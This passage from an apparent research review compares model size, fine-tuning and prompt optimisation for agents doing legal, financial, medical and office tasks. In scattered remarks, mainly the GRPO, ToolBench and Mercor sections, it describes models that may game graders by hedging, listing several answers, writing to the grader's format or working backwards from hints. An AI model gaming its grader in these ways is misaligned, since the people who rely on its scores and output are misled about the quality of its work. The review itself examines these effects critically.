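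Among the DeepSeek-R1 models, average accuracy rose from 69.5% at 8B to 81.8% at 70B, then fell to 76.0% at 671B. The fall is too large to be due to chance, but it may come from the test procedure. Bi and colleagues cut every response off at 2,048 tokens and marked it wrong if it had no answer by then, which penalises a model that reasons at length. They didn't count how often this happened to each model. The models also differ in more than size, because the smaller ones are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the largest one.

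Some other scores also look too low. Qwen3-235B scored 55.1% on the Chinese exams. In Cha and colleagues' study, the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-32B answered 89.6% of Chinese licensing questions correctly. Bi and colleagues included exams for senior specialists, but such a large difference suggests that the cutoff or the answer format hurt some models more than others.

On the US questions, gpt-oss-120b came first with 97.5%, far above the human pass mark of about 60%. Its two-point lead over Phi4-Reasoning could be luck, because the benchmark has only 453 English questions in total. gpt-oss-120b didn't make the overall top ten, so it averaged no more than 63.5% across the mostly Chinese exams. This gap is a reason for hospitals to test models in the language their staff use.

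Exam questions are also very different from an agent's work. Each question gives the relevant facts about the patient and a short list of answers, one of them correct. An agent working with real records has to find the relevant facts, notice what is missing and decide which question to answer. Bi and colleagues warn that exam scores don't demonstrate readiness for clinical use. The model gpt-oss-120b answered 97.5% of the US exam questions correctly but scored 30.0% on HealthBench Hard, which also involves no tools or records.

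### What models near 100B can do without further training

Without task-specific training, a model of this size can score well above the pass mark on medical exam questions in English, and gpt-oss-120b can handle about two-thirds of simulated retail requests. A model of this size can probably also write a useful first draft of a legal document. Even Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, met 42.5% of the rubric items on a sample of Harvey's public tasks before any legal training.

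Models near 100 billion parameters can't be relied on to finish professional work. In APEX-Agents, gpt-oss-120b passed 7.8% of the law tasks, 3.5% of the consulting tasks and 2.7% of the banking tasks. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is newer and ranks well above gpt-oss-120b in general ability, but it still failed more than 96% of Harvey's private tasks, so a lawyer would have to check and complete nearly everything it wrote.

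A lawyer would also have to check the work of the best model, which fails almost three-quarters of the same tasks. For a firm that reviews every document anyway, the practical difference between the two models is how long the corrections take. All-pass rates don't measure that, so a firm would learn more by timing its lawyers as they correct drafts from each model.

The banking and consulting results may already be out of date, because gpt-oss-120b is more than a year old and the best scores on APEX-Agents have risen a lot since January. The results are also not a limit on what a model of this size can learn, since Mercor (2026) reported in June that further training had raised gpt-oss-120b's pass rate on APEX-Agents from 5% to 25%.

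## Fine-tuning experiments

Mercor's 20-point gain from fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b is large compared with the gains from model size. At TAE-Bench's rate of about six points per doubling of parameters, a model would need to be roughly ten times as large to match that gain. This is only a rough guide because the benchmarks differ so much, but fine-tuning is worth considering before paying for a much bigger model. The value of fine-tuning depends on whether the model also improves at work it didn't train on, which partly depends on how it learned.

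### What each method updates, and from what signal

Supervised fine-tuning needs complete examples from an expert or a stronger model. The model being trained predicts each example one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the example's next token more likely. Every token the agent should write provides some training signal.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a grader instead. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version, the model attempts each task several times. The grader gives each attempt a reward, and training then uses the attempt's advantage:

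advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose a model attempts the expense audit four times, and the attempts meet 2, 4, 4 and 6 items of an eight-item rubric. If the reward is the share of items met, training moves the model towards the last attempt and away from the first. If only a perfect answer earns a reward, all four attempts get zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Rubric rewards therefore suit professional work, where perfect answers are rare. But the model may learn to satisfy the grader in ways no employer would accept, such as giving several answers to a question that has only one.

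Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how many numbers training changes, and it works with either method. It leaves each of the model's weight matrices, W, as it was and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

new W = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. If the rank r is 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so training changes about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as the full matrix has. The constant α scales the addition.

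LoRA mainly saves memory. Training every weight typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the optimiser stores several values for each one, so a 120B model needs nearly two terabytes. With LoRA, the optimiser stores those values only for the added matrices, so organisations that own one or two servers can fine-tune models of this size.

### A controlled comparison

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared the methods on six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B parameters. The researchers, who work at the business communications company Dialpad, trained each model on one of three public datasets of tool calls, or on a mixture of all three, and then tested it on 1,000 questions from each dataset. An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced every expected call exactly.

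The experiments used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO for reinforcement learning. The reward was 0.2 for a valid format, up to 0.3 for the right tools and up to 0.5 for the right arguments, minus 0.1 for each extra call. For example, an agent that searches the policy file for "wine" when it should search for "alcohol" gets one of its two arguments right and scores 0.75.

When models were tested on questions from the dataset they had trained on, supervised fine-tuning improved every model and was the best method in 15 of 18 comparisons. It also reduced the effect of model size. On xLAM, a dataset of single requests that each need at least one tool call, the 32B model led the 0.6B model by 12.3 points before fine-tuning and by 3.1 points after both were fine-tuned on xLAM. The fine-tuned 0.6B model scored 85.6%, higher than the 32B model's 78.3% before fine-tuning.

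The results were very different when models trained on one dataset and took another's test. These are scores on xLAM's test, including those of models that trained on Glaive, a dataset of chatbot conversations:

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Supervised, on Glaive | Reinforcement learning, on Glaive | Supervised, on xLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 66.0% | 45.5% | 70.9% | 85.6% |
| 1.7B | 68.1% | 43.5% | 72.8% | 87.2% |
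| 4B | 76.6% | 68.4% | 79.2% | 88.0% |
| 8B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 77.7% | 87.7% |
| 14B | 77.8% | 76.7% | 79.0% | 89.7% |
| 32B | 78.3% | 80.5% | 79.3% | 88.7% |

Training on Glaive made the smallest models much worse at xLAM, probably because 73% of Glaive's examples call no tool and none makes several calls at once, while more than half of xLAM's examples make several. Larger models got less worse, and the 32B model improved slightly. So size seems to have helped models keep the skills they already had, though it mattered less for the skill they were trained on.

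Laskar and colleagues report that reinforcement learning was best in 29 of 54 comparisons in which the training and test datasets differed, and that it led supervised fine-tuning by an average of less than a point. But 18 of the 54 used the training mixture, which includes data from the same source as each test. In the other 36, reinforcement learning was best in 25 and supervised fine-tuning in eight, and reinforcement learning led by an average of 1.4 points.

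Neither method reliably improved performance on unfamiliar datasets. Compared with no training, supervised fine-tuning raised the score in only 11 of the 36 cases and lowered it by two points on average. Reinforcement learning raised it in 26, usually by a few points, but three drops of between 19 and 35 points brought its average change to slightly below zero. All three drops occurred in models trained on ToolACE and tested on xLAM. More than half of ToolACE's examples call no tool, so these models may have learned not to call tools even when they should.

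Models trained on the mixture avoided these failures and scored only one to five points below a specialist on the specialist's own test. A company with records from several kinds of work would therefore probably do better to train on all of them. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning brought no consistent benefit, although each stage had only half of the data.

LoRA also beat full training of the 4B model on all three datasets, by 3.5 to 7.6 points. On two of them, the model scored lower after full training than before it, including when tested on the dataset it was trained on. The experiment covers only one model family, and most of its tasks need far fewer steps than professional work.

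### Small specialists

Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues at Amazon (2025) make the most extreme claim for a small model in *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 2022 model, on 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use public web services. The fine-tuned model passed 77.55% of 1,100 test queries, compared with 26.0% for ChatGPT and 30.2% for a 7B model that other researchers had trained on the same collection.

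The baselines were old by 2025, and ChatGPT graded each solution without needing to run the calls. The small model scored about the same on the simplest single-tool queries (78.5%) and the hardest multi-tool ones (80.0%), while ChatGPT fell from 33.0% to 5.0%. Jhandi and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign of reliability. It could also mean that the model learned to write solutions in a form the grader accepts, however hard the task. The researchers acknowledge that they optimised the model for ToolBench's criteria, and that it may not generalise to other tools or handle ambiguous requests.

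A finance model provides a better test. Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) describes a project with researchers at UC Berkeley, who used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to answer questions from companies' annual reports. The agent has to find the right tables, check their columns, write a database query and calculate the answer. The training data had 5,110 questions and answers about 207 companies, according to rLLM, the Berkeley group, and each training run cost under $500.

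In rLLM's *FinQA Overview* (2026), fine-tuning raised the 4B model's score on 290 test questions from 27.9% to 59.7%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen3-235B. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 4% of the time, so the 4B model's lead is probably real. It also led by 26.6% to 18.9% on 79 harder questions that need several tables, but that is a difference of only six questions and could easily be luck.

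However, only the smaller model seems to have been trained on financial questions. The researchers list the 235B model under its ordinary name and give no sign that they trained it. The result therefore shows that specialised training can outweigh a nearly 60-fold difference in size, but not that size no longer matters. When Xu and colleagues gave four sizes of Qwen3 the same training, the larger models stayed ahead.

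Other scores on the same benchmark also count against Snorkel's conclusion that tool discipline matters rather than scale. In Snorkel AI's *Building FinQA* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 66.6% without financial training, answering about 20 more questions correctly than the trained 4B model. Qwen3.5-397B scored 74.0% and Kimi K2.5 81.0%. A bank that already has the hardware for a 120B model would not gain accuracy by switching to the 4B one, though it would save money on each query.

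Surprisingly, models trained only on single-table questions scored higher on an internal test (66.3%) than models trained on both single-table and multi-table questions (61.6%). Training on the simpler questions apparently built habits that also helped with the harder ones, such as inspecting a table before querying it and trying again after an error.

Narrow training can also work on a company's own data. Ramp, a financial software company, trained a 35B Qwen3.5 model to retrieve information from its spreadsheets. Prime Intellect, which sells the training service Ramp used, reports that accuracy rose by 10 points to 66.25%, compared with 61.88% for Claude Opus 4.6. The agent retrieves information for a larger system and doesn't do the financial analysis itself.

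### Mercor's experiments with professional tasks

The longest series of experiments on whole professional tasks comes from Mercor. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes the first. Applied Compute, a company that trains agents for businesses, used reinforcement learning to train GLM-4.6, a 355B-parameter model, on 874 tasks in 50 simulated projects, none of which appear in APEX-Agents.

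After fine-tuning, the model passed nearly twice as many benchmark tasks on one attempt, and three times as many in corporate law. But it had passed only 3.8% of tasks before fine-tuning, so it still failed more than 90% of them afterward.

In one legal task, the agent had to work out whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with US tax law. The untrained model assumed that the payments matched each person's share of the company and wrote a professional-looking memo approving them. The trained model spent nine steps reading sections of the tax code, wrote short programs to check the payments, and found that the company had overpaid one shareholder in two separate years.

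Applied Compute then trained the newer GLM-4.7, also with 355B parameters, on almost 2,000 tasks. The trained model passed 26.6% of the corporate law tasks, the best score at the time (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*). It also rose from 17th place to fourth in the ranking by average share of rubric items met across all three professions.

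Fine-tuning also changed how the model worked. Before training, it ran code in 19% of its attempts and often repeated the same broken call. After training, it ran code in 98% of its attempts and needed an average of 43 steps instead of 72. However, it used about four times as many tokens, mainly because it read large files in full.

The size of this improvement is uncertain because Foody and colleagues tested the trained and untrained models in different harnesses, and the trained model's final answers were about three times as long. They considered the increase in length moderate and attributed it partly to the untrained model giving up early. But they ran these tests before Mercor stopped giving credit for hedged answers, so some of the improvement may have come from listing several possibilities.

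Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a more open experiment, with published training code, model weights and records of the test runs. Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B on 1,928 tasks using only reinforcement learning, and its pass rate on APEX-Agents rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. A 35B model from the newer Qwen3.6 series received the same training. Both gained 10 to 12 points, so the improvement was about the same for a model more than ten times as large. The 35B model improved most in law and the 397B model in consulting.

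Before training, Mercor read through failed attempts and found that the harness had caused many of them. A PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it worked, and a PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns. Fixing problems like these raised the untrained 35B model's average reward from 22.7% to 28.7%, about as much as one pass through the training tasks would have. A company that skips this step might spend money training a model to work around faulty software.

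The details of the training algorithm mattered less. The best single change, which stopped the longest attempts from dominating the training, added 3.9 points. Mercor, which sells data, concludes that data matters more than algorithms. That may be true, but this experiment didn't vary the data.

### Training on Harvey's legal tasks

On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which has much longer rubrics, training has so far improved partial credit more convincingly than the share of tasks fully completed. Harvey and Applied Compute trained GLM-5.1, whose predecessor, GLM-5, has 744B parameters (Willison, *GLM-5*, 2026). Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that the share of rubric items the model met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%. The trained model therefore missed about 40% fewer items. But Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports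 that it met every item on only 12.6% of tasks.

A similar pattern appeared with Nemotron 3 Ultra, an Nvidia model with 550B total and 55B active parameters. After legal training, it met 83% of the rubric items, according to Trajectory, the company that trained it. Its all-pass rate rose from 0% to 5.8%. Kimi K2.6 passed 15 of 100 tasks after legal training, up from 11, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about 40% of the time.

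The largest model had the largest gain in completed tasks. Harvey fine-tuned Kimi-K3, which has 2,800B parameters, to produce Tenet. Harvey reports that Tenet completes almost twice as many held-out tasks as Kimi-K3, a rise of nine percentage points. On a separate set of contract tasks, Tenet gained two points. The strong starting model may have helped, because a model that already meets most of a rubric has fewer mistakes to correct before it passes. A buyer can't expect a 120B model to gain nine points from the same training.

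Training may also help an agent recognize when it has no answer. Scale AI used reinforcement learning to train an open-weight model on legal reasoning. The trained model scored 83.6%, compared with 79.6% for the best untrained model. On questions that had no answer, it made one up 21% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5. The lower rate of invented answers could matter more in legal work, since an invented answer takes longer to detect than an admission that the documents don't contain one.

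Thomson Reuters developed Thomson, a general-purpose model, by further training an existing model for legal, tax and other professional work. The company reports that Thomson performs competitively with recent frontier models on many kinds of task, including agentic ones, and that the project needed far less computing power and staff than people commonly assume. This supports the idea that a professional publisher can build its own model, but because the project changed so much at once, there is little evidence of which part of the training helped.

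### Direct tests near 100B

Few experiments have trained a model near 100 billion parameters on long agent tasks and reported its scores before and after. In the clearest one, Surge AI, which sells training tasks to AI developers, trained Qwen3.5-122B with LoRA on office tasks that involve spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. The tasks generally take at least 25 to 40 rounds of tool use.

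Surge first tried reinforcement learning with a reward only for complete success. Given four attempts at each task, the 122B model earned a reward on 16.8% of the tasks and a 35B model on 2.4%. A larger starting model can therefore learn from many more tasks when the reward is strict. Surge then gave credit for each requirement met, and the share of tasks with some reward rose to 82.7% for the 122B model. It also added a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, so that the model could make some progress on tasks where it had made none.

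The final model's pass rate rose by 17.3 points on tasks held out of training, to within about one point of GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort. The untrained model often read the right files and drafted a script, then stopped without producing the document. In one task, the agent had to compare four library reports with a catalogue and write a list of changes. Both the untrained model and the one with only supervised training collected the right evidence but never wrote the file. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote the file and checked its contents.

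The gpt-oss-120b result is more directly about professional work. Trajectory trained the model with a form of self-distillation, which the company's founder, Ronak Malde, explained in a talk covered by AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026). The model attempts a task, and a second copy receives the same task with a hint about how to solve it. The second copy estimates how likely each possible next token should have been at every point in the attempt, and training moves the original model towards those estimates. The model therefore learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but gets a signal for every token, as in supervised fine-tuning.

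Malde reported that the method became unstable at around 120B parameters on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls. When an attempt strayed far from what the hinted copy would have done, the copy tried to correct it at every step, and the model learned to fill its reasoning with words such as "wait" and "but". Trajectory responded by weighting each step in training according to how much the two copies' outputs differ. It also filters the hints, because a hint that contains the answer can teach the model to work backwards from an answer it won't have in real use.

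Malde said a 120B model trained with these changes did better on APEX-Agents than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but he gave no scores for that comparison. When Mercor announced the rise to 25%, it did not say how many training tasks it used or whether the test tasks were new to the model. If they were new, training brought gpt-oss-120b level with the best closed model Mercor had tested in January, though it would still fail three-quarters of the tasks.

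| Model | Total parameters | Training data | Change in score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 5,110 finance questions | 27.9% to 59.7% | rLLM |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35B | 1,928 professional tasks | Up 10 to 12 points | Mercor |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | Professional tasks | 5% to 25% | Mercor |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122B | Long office tasks | Up 17.3 points | Surge AI |
| GLM-4.6 | 355B | 874 professional tasks | 3.8%, nearly doubled | Foody and colleagues |
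| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B | 1,928 professional tasks | 16.1% to 27.3% | Mercor |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B | Legal tasks | 0% to 5.8% | Trajectory, with Harvey |
| GLM-5.1 | 744B for GLM-5 | Legal tasks | 85.3% to 91.3% of rubric items | Applied Compute, with Harvey |
| Kimi-K3 | 2,800B | Legal tasks | Up 9 points | Harvey |

The gains aren't comparable across benchmarks, and the table doesn't show that models of any particular size learn best. It also doesn't include failed experiments, which companies have little reason to publish.

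Almost everyone who reported these results has a commercial interest in them. Mercor and Surge sell training tasks, Applied Compute and Trajectory sell training, and Harvey sells legal software. Mercor and Harvey also measured the improvement on benchmarks they created. These interests don't make the scores wrong, and outsiders can repeat Mercor's September test because it published the weights. But no independent team has yet compared models of several sizes after the same professional training, as Laskar and colleagues did for single calls.

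### Whether the gains carry over to other work

Some of these companies also tested their models on other benchmarks. Surge's gains shrank as the tests moved further from its training tasks. Its 122B model gained 9.6 points on Toolathlon, which also uses long tasks across many applications, 5.3 on the customer service tasks of τ²-Bench and 3.5 on the fourth version of BFCL. Toolathlon is the least independent of these tests because Surge named its training collection after it, but the training data included none of Toolathlon's tasks. Even on Toolathlon, the model improved by only about half as much as it did on the held-back tasks.

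Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, ran similar tests on the trained GLM-4.7:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional tasks in 44 occupations | 55.0% | 62.7% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many applications | 26.5% | 34.6% |
| APEX | Professional questions, no tools | 52.5% | 58.2% |

The GDPval figures are the share of answers that expert judges rated at least as good as a human professional's, and they come from a single run. On APEX, the model improved most in medicine and law, though none of the training tasks were medical. In one medical task, both versions identified the right categories of test, but only the trained version included details such as which veins to scan. Robinson attributes the improvement to better working habits. Longer answers could also have helped, because they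 cover more of the details on a rubric. The finance score fell slightly, within the margin of error, even though the training included corporate finance.

Training can also make a model dependent on the harness it trained in. Mercor tested its Qwen models in a different harness, OpenCode, where they had no office tools and had to do everything with code and files. The models kept most of their improvement on APEX-Agents, and both also improved on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The 35B model kept more of its gain than the 397B model did, probably because it had learned to rely on code during training. A company that expects to change its agent software may therefore want to train on general tools instead of specially built ones.

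Harvey's Tenet improved on two legal benchmarks written by other companies (the corporate law tasks in APEX-Agents and Crosby's Redline Bench), which makes it less likely that Tenet merely learned the quirks of Harvey's grader. Harvey's training partner, Fireworks AI, found no significant loss on tests of legal knowledge.

These results are more encouraging than those of Laskar and colleagues, whose models often got worse on unfamiliar datasets. Most of the models behind these results were much larger, and in Laskar's experiment larger models lost less from narrow training. The tasks also differed. Models trained on a dataset of single calls learn which exact call its creators expected, and another dataset may require a different one. Models trained on long professional tasks learned to open the relevant files, check calculations and produce the finished document, which helps in almost any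 office job.

Training did not seem to add much general knowledge. The trained GLM-4.7 and both of Mercor's Qwen models scored about the same as before on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two tests of difficult academic questions. These results should ease concerns about damaging a model's other abilities. They also suggest that training on a few thousand tasks teaches a model to use what it knows and what it can look up, and that a 120B model with gaps in its medical knowledge would still have most of those gaps after similar training.

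## Prompt and workflow experiments

A prompt can supply knowledge that fine-tuning on a few thousand tasks doesn't seem to add. A prompt works best when the model has the ability but lacks information. Adding one sentence made large Qwen models search for a tool in the *Lomekwi* division test. A list of the right tools hardly helped in VTC-Bench, where the models may have had trouble seeing the images.

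A new prompt or workflow may raise a score because the model makes better use of its own abilities, because a stronger model or a human expert did part of the thinking, or because the agent used more computation on each task. For a bank that keeps its records on its own machines, one-off help with writing a prompt is easier to accept than an agent that consults an outside model on every task.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

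Many recent experiments use GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, a method of prompt optimisation. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe these steps:

1. Score a simple starting prompt on a set of validation tasks.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting one, and run the agent with it on a few training tasks. Save the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the grader's comments, such as an error message or a list of missed rubric items.
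3. Give these records to a language model, called the reflection model, which looks for the causes of the failures and rewrites the instructions.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it beats the old one, score it on all the validation tasks and add it to the pool.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

GEPA doesn't always pick the best prompt in step 2. Suppose it has three prompts for the expense audit and four claims for validation:

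| Prompt | Added instruction | Claims it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| A | Take off alcohol before applying the limit | 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | Convert foreign currency first | 1 and 4 |
| C | Check each amount against the receipt | 1 and 2 |

A search that always continued from the best prompt would choose A and lose the currency rule. GEPA drops C because A solves every claim that C does and one more, but it keeps B because no other prompt solves claim 4. It then chooses between A and B at random, in proportion to the number of claims on which each has the best score, so it picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. A later rewrite of B might add the alcohol rule and solve all four claims.

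On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this way of choosing prompts raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always continuing from the best prompt.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, on Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
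| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. Most of GEPA's six-point lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, it leads by less than a point on average.

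Both of those tasks require a second search that depends on what the first one found. For HotpotQA, a prompt that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini included an instruction to look for connected documents that the first search had missed, instead of rephrasing the question. A model can follow such a rule immediately, while reinforcement learning has to find the behaviour by trial and error. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, which has fewer rules of this kind.

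GRPO added only one point on HotpotQA, so a better training setup might have narrowed the gap, though Agrawal and colleagues got similar results whether they used LoRA or trained every weight. Their tasks were also much shorter than the professional tasks on which reinforcement learning has added 10 to 20 points.

### The test on gpt-oss-120b

The most direct test near 100B parameters is in Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization*. Databricks, a data software company whose researchers helped develop GEPA, used GEPA on IE Bench, its own test of extracting information from business documents in finance, law, commerce and healthcare. Some documents are over 100 pages long, and some tasks have more than 70 fields to fill in.

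With its original prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored below Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. GEPA raised its score by 4.3 points, which put it about 3% ahead of both Claude models with their original prompts (2.2 points ahead of Opus 4.1). It was about 90 times cheaper to run than Opus 4.1 and 20 times cheaper than Sonnet 4.

However, GEPA helped the Claude models even more, raising Sonnet 4's score by 4.8 points and Opus 4.1's by 6.4. These figures imply that Opus 4.1 led gpt-oss-120b by about 2.1 points when neither had an optimised prompt and by about 4.2 points when both did. Optimisation made the smaller model good enough to replace an unoptimised larger one, but it didn't narrow the gap when both were optimised.

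Little of gpt-oss-120b's gain came from using a stronger model to rewrite its prompts. It gained 4.3 points with Sonnet 4 as the reflection model and 4.0 points when it rewrote its own prompts. Using the same model for both is useful for a company with confidential records, because the reflection model reads the failed runs and any documents they contain. A much smaller model might not be able to rewrite its own prompts well. Decagon's *Optimizing GEPA for production* reports that small reflection models such as GPT-4o-mini failed in Decagon's tests.

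Databricks also compared GEPA with supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1, using part of IE Bench. Fine-tuning added 1.9 points, GEPA added 2.1, and the two together added 4.8. The gap between GEPA and fine-tuning is too small to show which is better, but the combined result suggests that a company can gain more by using both.

Extraction is a narrower task than professional judgement. The agent receives a list of fields, and the answers are usually somewhere in the document, whereas a lawyer reviewing the same contract has to decide which clauses matter and notice what is missing. The experiment therefore supports using a 120B model to fill in a table of contract terms, but it is weak evidence that the model could write legal advice based on that table.

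GEPA's *Use Cases*, a page of success stories, also reports that GEPA cut gpt-oss-120b's error score on a data-labelling task from 8.83 to 4.86. For the 12B Gemma 3 model, the score fell from 46.88 to 17.26, and the share of malformed outputs fell from 40% to under 3%. The smaller model improved more, but its final error score was still about twice gpt-oss-120b's score with its original prompt.

### Tests with newer models

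Later tests of GEPA use other tasks, and their results vary widely. In a team game described in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), GEPA raised Qwen3.6-27B's validation score from 39.3% to 92.3%. The model's teams succeeded in 77.1% of new games. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect validation score from the start, so a better prompt couldn't raise it. A weaker model can gain more from optimisation simply because it has more room to improve.

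*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA in October on two models running on Apple computers. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the prompts.

| Model | Test | One-line prompt | Hand-written prompt | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (284B) | MATH-500 | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
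| DeepSeek V4 Flash (284B) | HotpotQA | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | HotpotQA | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 |

The mathematics gains are too large to be due to chance, but DeepSeek's doesn't seem to come from better mathematical reasoning. Giummarra and colleagues examined the 18 problems that DeepSeek got right only with the new prompt. With the old prompt, it had run out of tokens before answering 12 of them, and had answered the other six correctly but in a format that the scoring program rejected. Finishing within the token limit and using the right format are still useful in an agent.

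On HotpotQA, GEPA found nothing better than the one-line prompt for Qwen and returned it unchanged. This is consistent with the 20-point gain in the original experiment, where the system had to search for its evidence. Giummarra and colleagues put ten paragraphs, including the two relevant ones, in the prompt, so advice on what to search for would have been useless.

They also show how easily a search can find a prompt that only looks better. If an optimiser tries k prompts on n validation tasks, and none is truly better than the original, the best will still appear to gain roughly

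(σ ÷ √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the two prompts' scores. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's chosen prompt had gained only 1.3 points in validation, and it did slightly worse than the original on new questions. Another optimiser, SkillOpt, gained 15.6 points in validation with Qwen and then lost 3.2 on new questions. A company should therefore keep some tasks out of the search entirely and judge the final prompt on those.

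An optimised prompt can also fit its training tasks too closely. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) used GEPA on a GPT-5.5 agent that works through a computer's command line. The agent's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8% on the tasks used for optimisation. On the full set, which included new tasks, it passed 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the original agent. These percentages are consistent with 22 tasks attempted twice each, in which case the difference would be a single attempt. The prompt is stronger evidence of the problem, because it had grown from 5 lines to 103 and much of it was lessons about individual tasks.

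A second round of optimisation that included the new tasks raised the pass rate to 72.7%. The researchers work for RELAI, whose optimiser performed best in the same tests.

### Moving a prompt to another model

Prompts optimised for one model can still help after a company switches to another. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, and its average score rose by 9.0 points. With prompts that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini itself, the score rose by 12.2 points, so most of the benefit carried over.

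In other tests, prompts optimised for one model did not always help another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) optimised prompts for chess puzzles and tried them on other models. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised the score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), where models judged whether one statement follows from another, a prompt optimised for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. *APO-DD* (2026) used prompts to separate overlapping conversations in a group chat. Some prompts that helped Qwen3.5-9B made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with the starting prompt.

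Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and concluded that the gains were specific to that model. Their scores don't clearly support this conclusion, and they imply that each test had only 36 questions. DeepSeek's optimised prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's algebra score by four questions and DeepSeek's own by three. It didn't raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's algebra score, and Claude did better on both tests with a hand-written prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

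A likely explanation is that optimised prompts mix two kinds of advice. Facts about the task, such as what a field on a form means, should help any model that lacks them, but corrections for one model's recurring mistakes may be useless or harmful to another. Since the prompts don't separate the two, a company that switches models should test its old prompt against a plain one and probably run the optimiser again.

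### Expert rules for scoring clot risk

People with specialist knowledge can also write the missing instructions themselves. *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Chinese hospital records. The models had to find the risk factors for blood clots that make up two standard scores, Padua (11 items) and Caprini (38 items), and ordinary software then added up the points.

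Ma and colleagues compared three prompts. The basic prompt had only the task and output format, and the second added medical definitions and worked examples. The expert prompt, which nineteen specialists agreed on over three rounds of review, had rules for judging each item and phrases doctors typically use in their notes.

Ma and colleagues ran six open-weight models on a local server: Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B, the 80B Qwen3-Next, GLM-4.6 (355B) and DeepSeek-V3 (about 670B). On 50 development cases, the expert prompt beat both alternatives on both scores for every model. Qwen3-Next did best overall, so they tested it on 200 patients from 20 other hospitals. F1, the measure used below, is 1 if a model finds every risk factor and reports no false ones.

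| Score | Basic prompt | Definitions and examples | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padua | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Caprini | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

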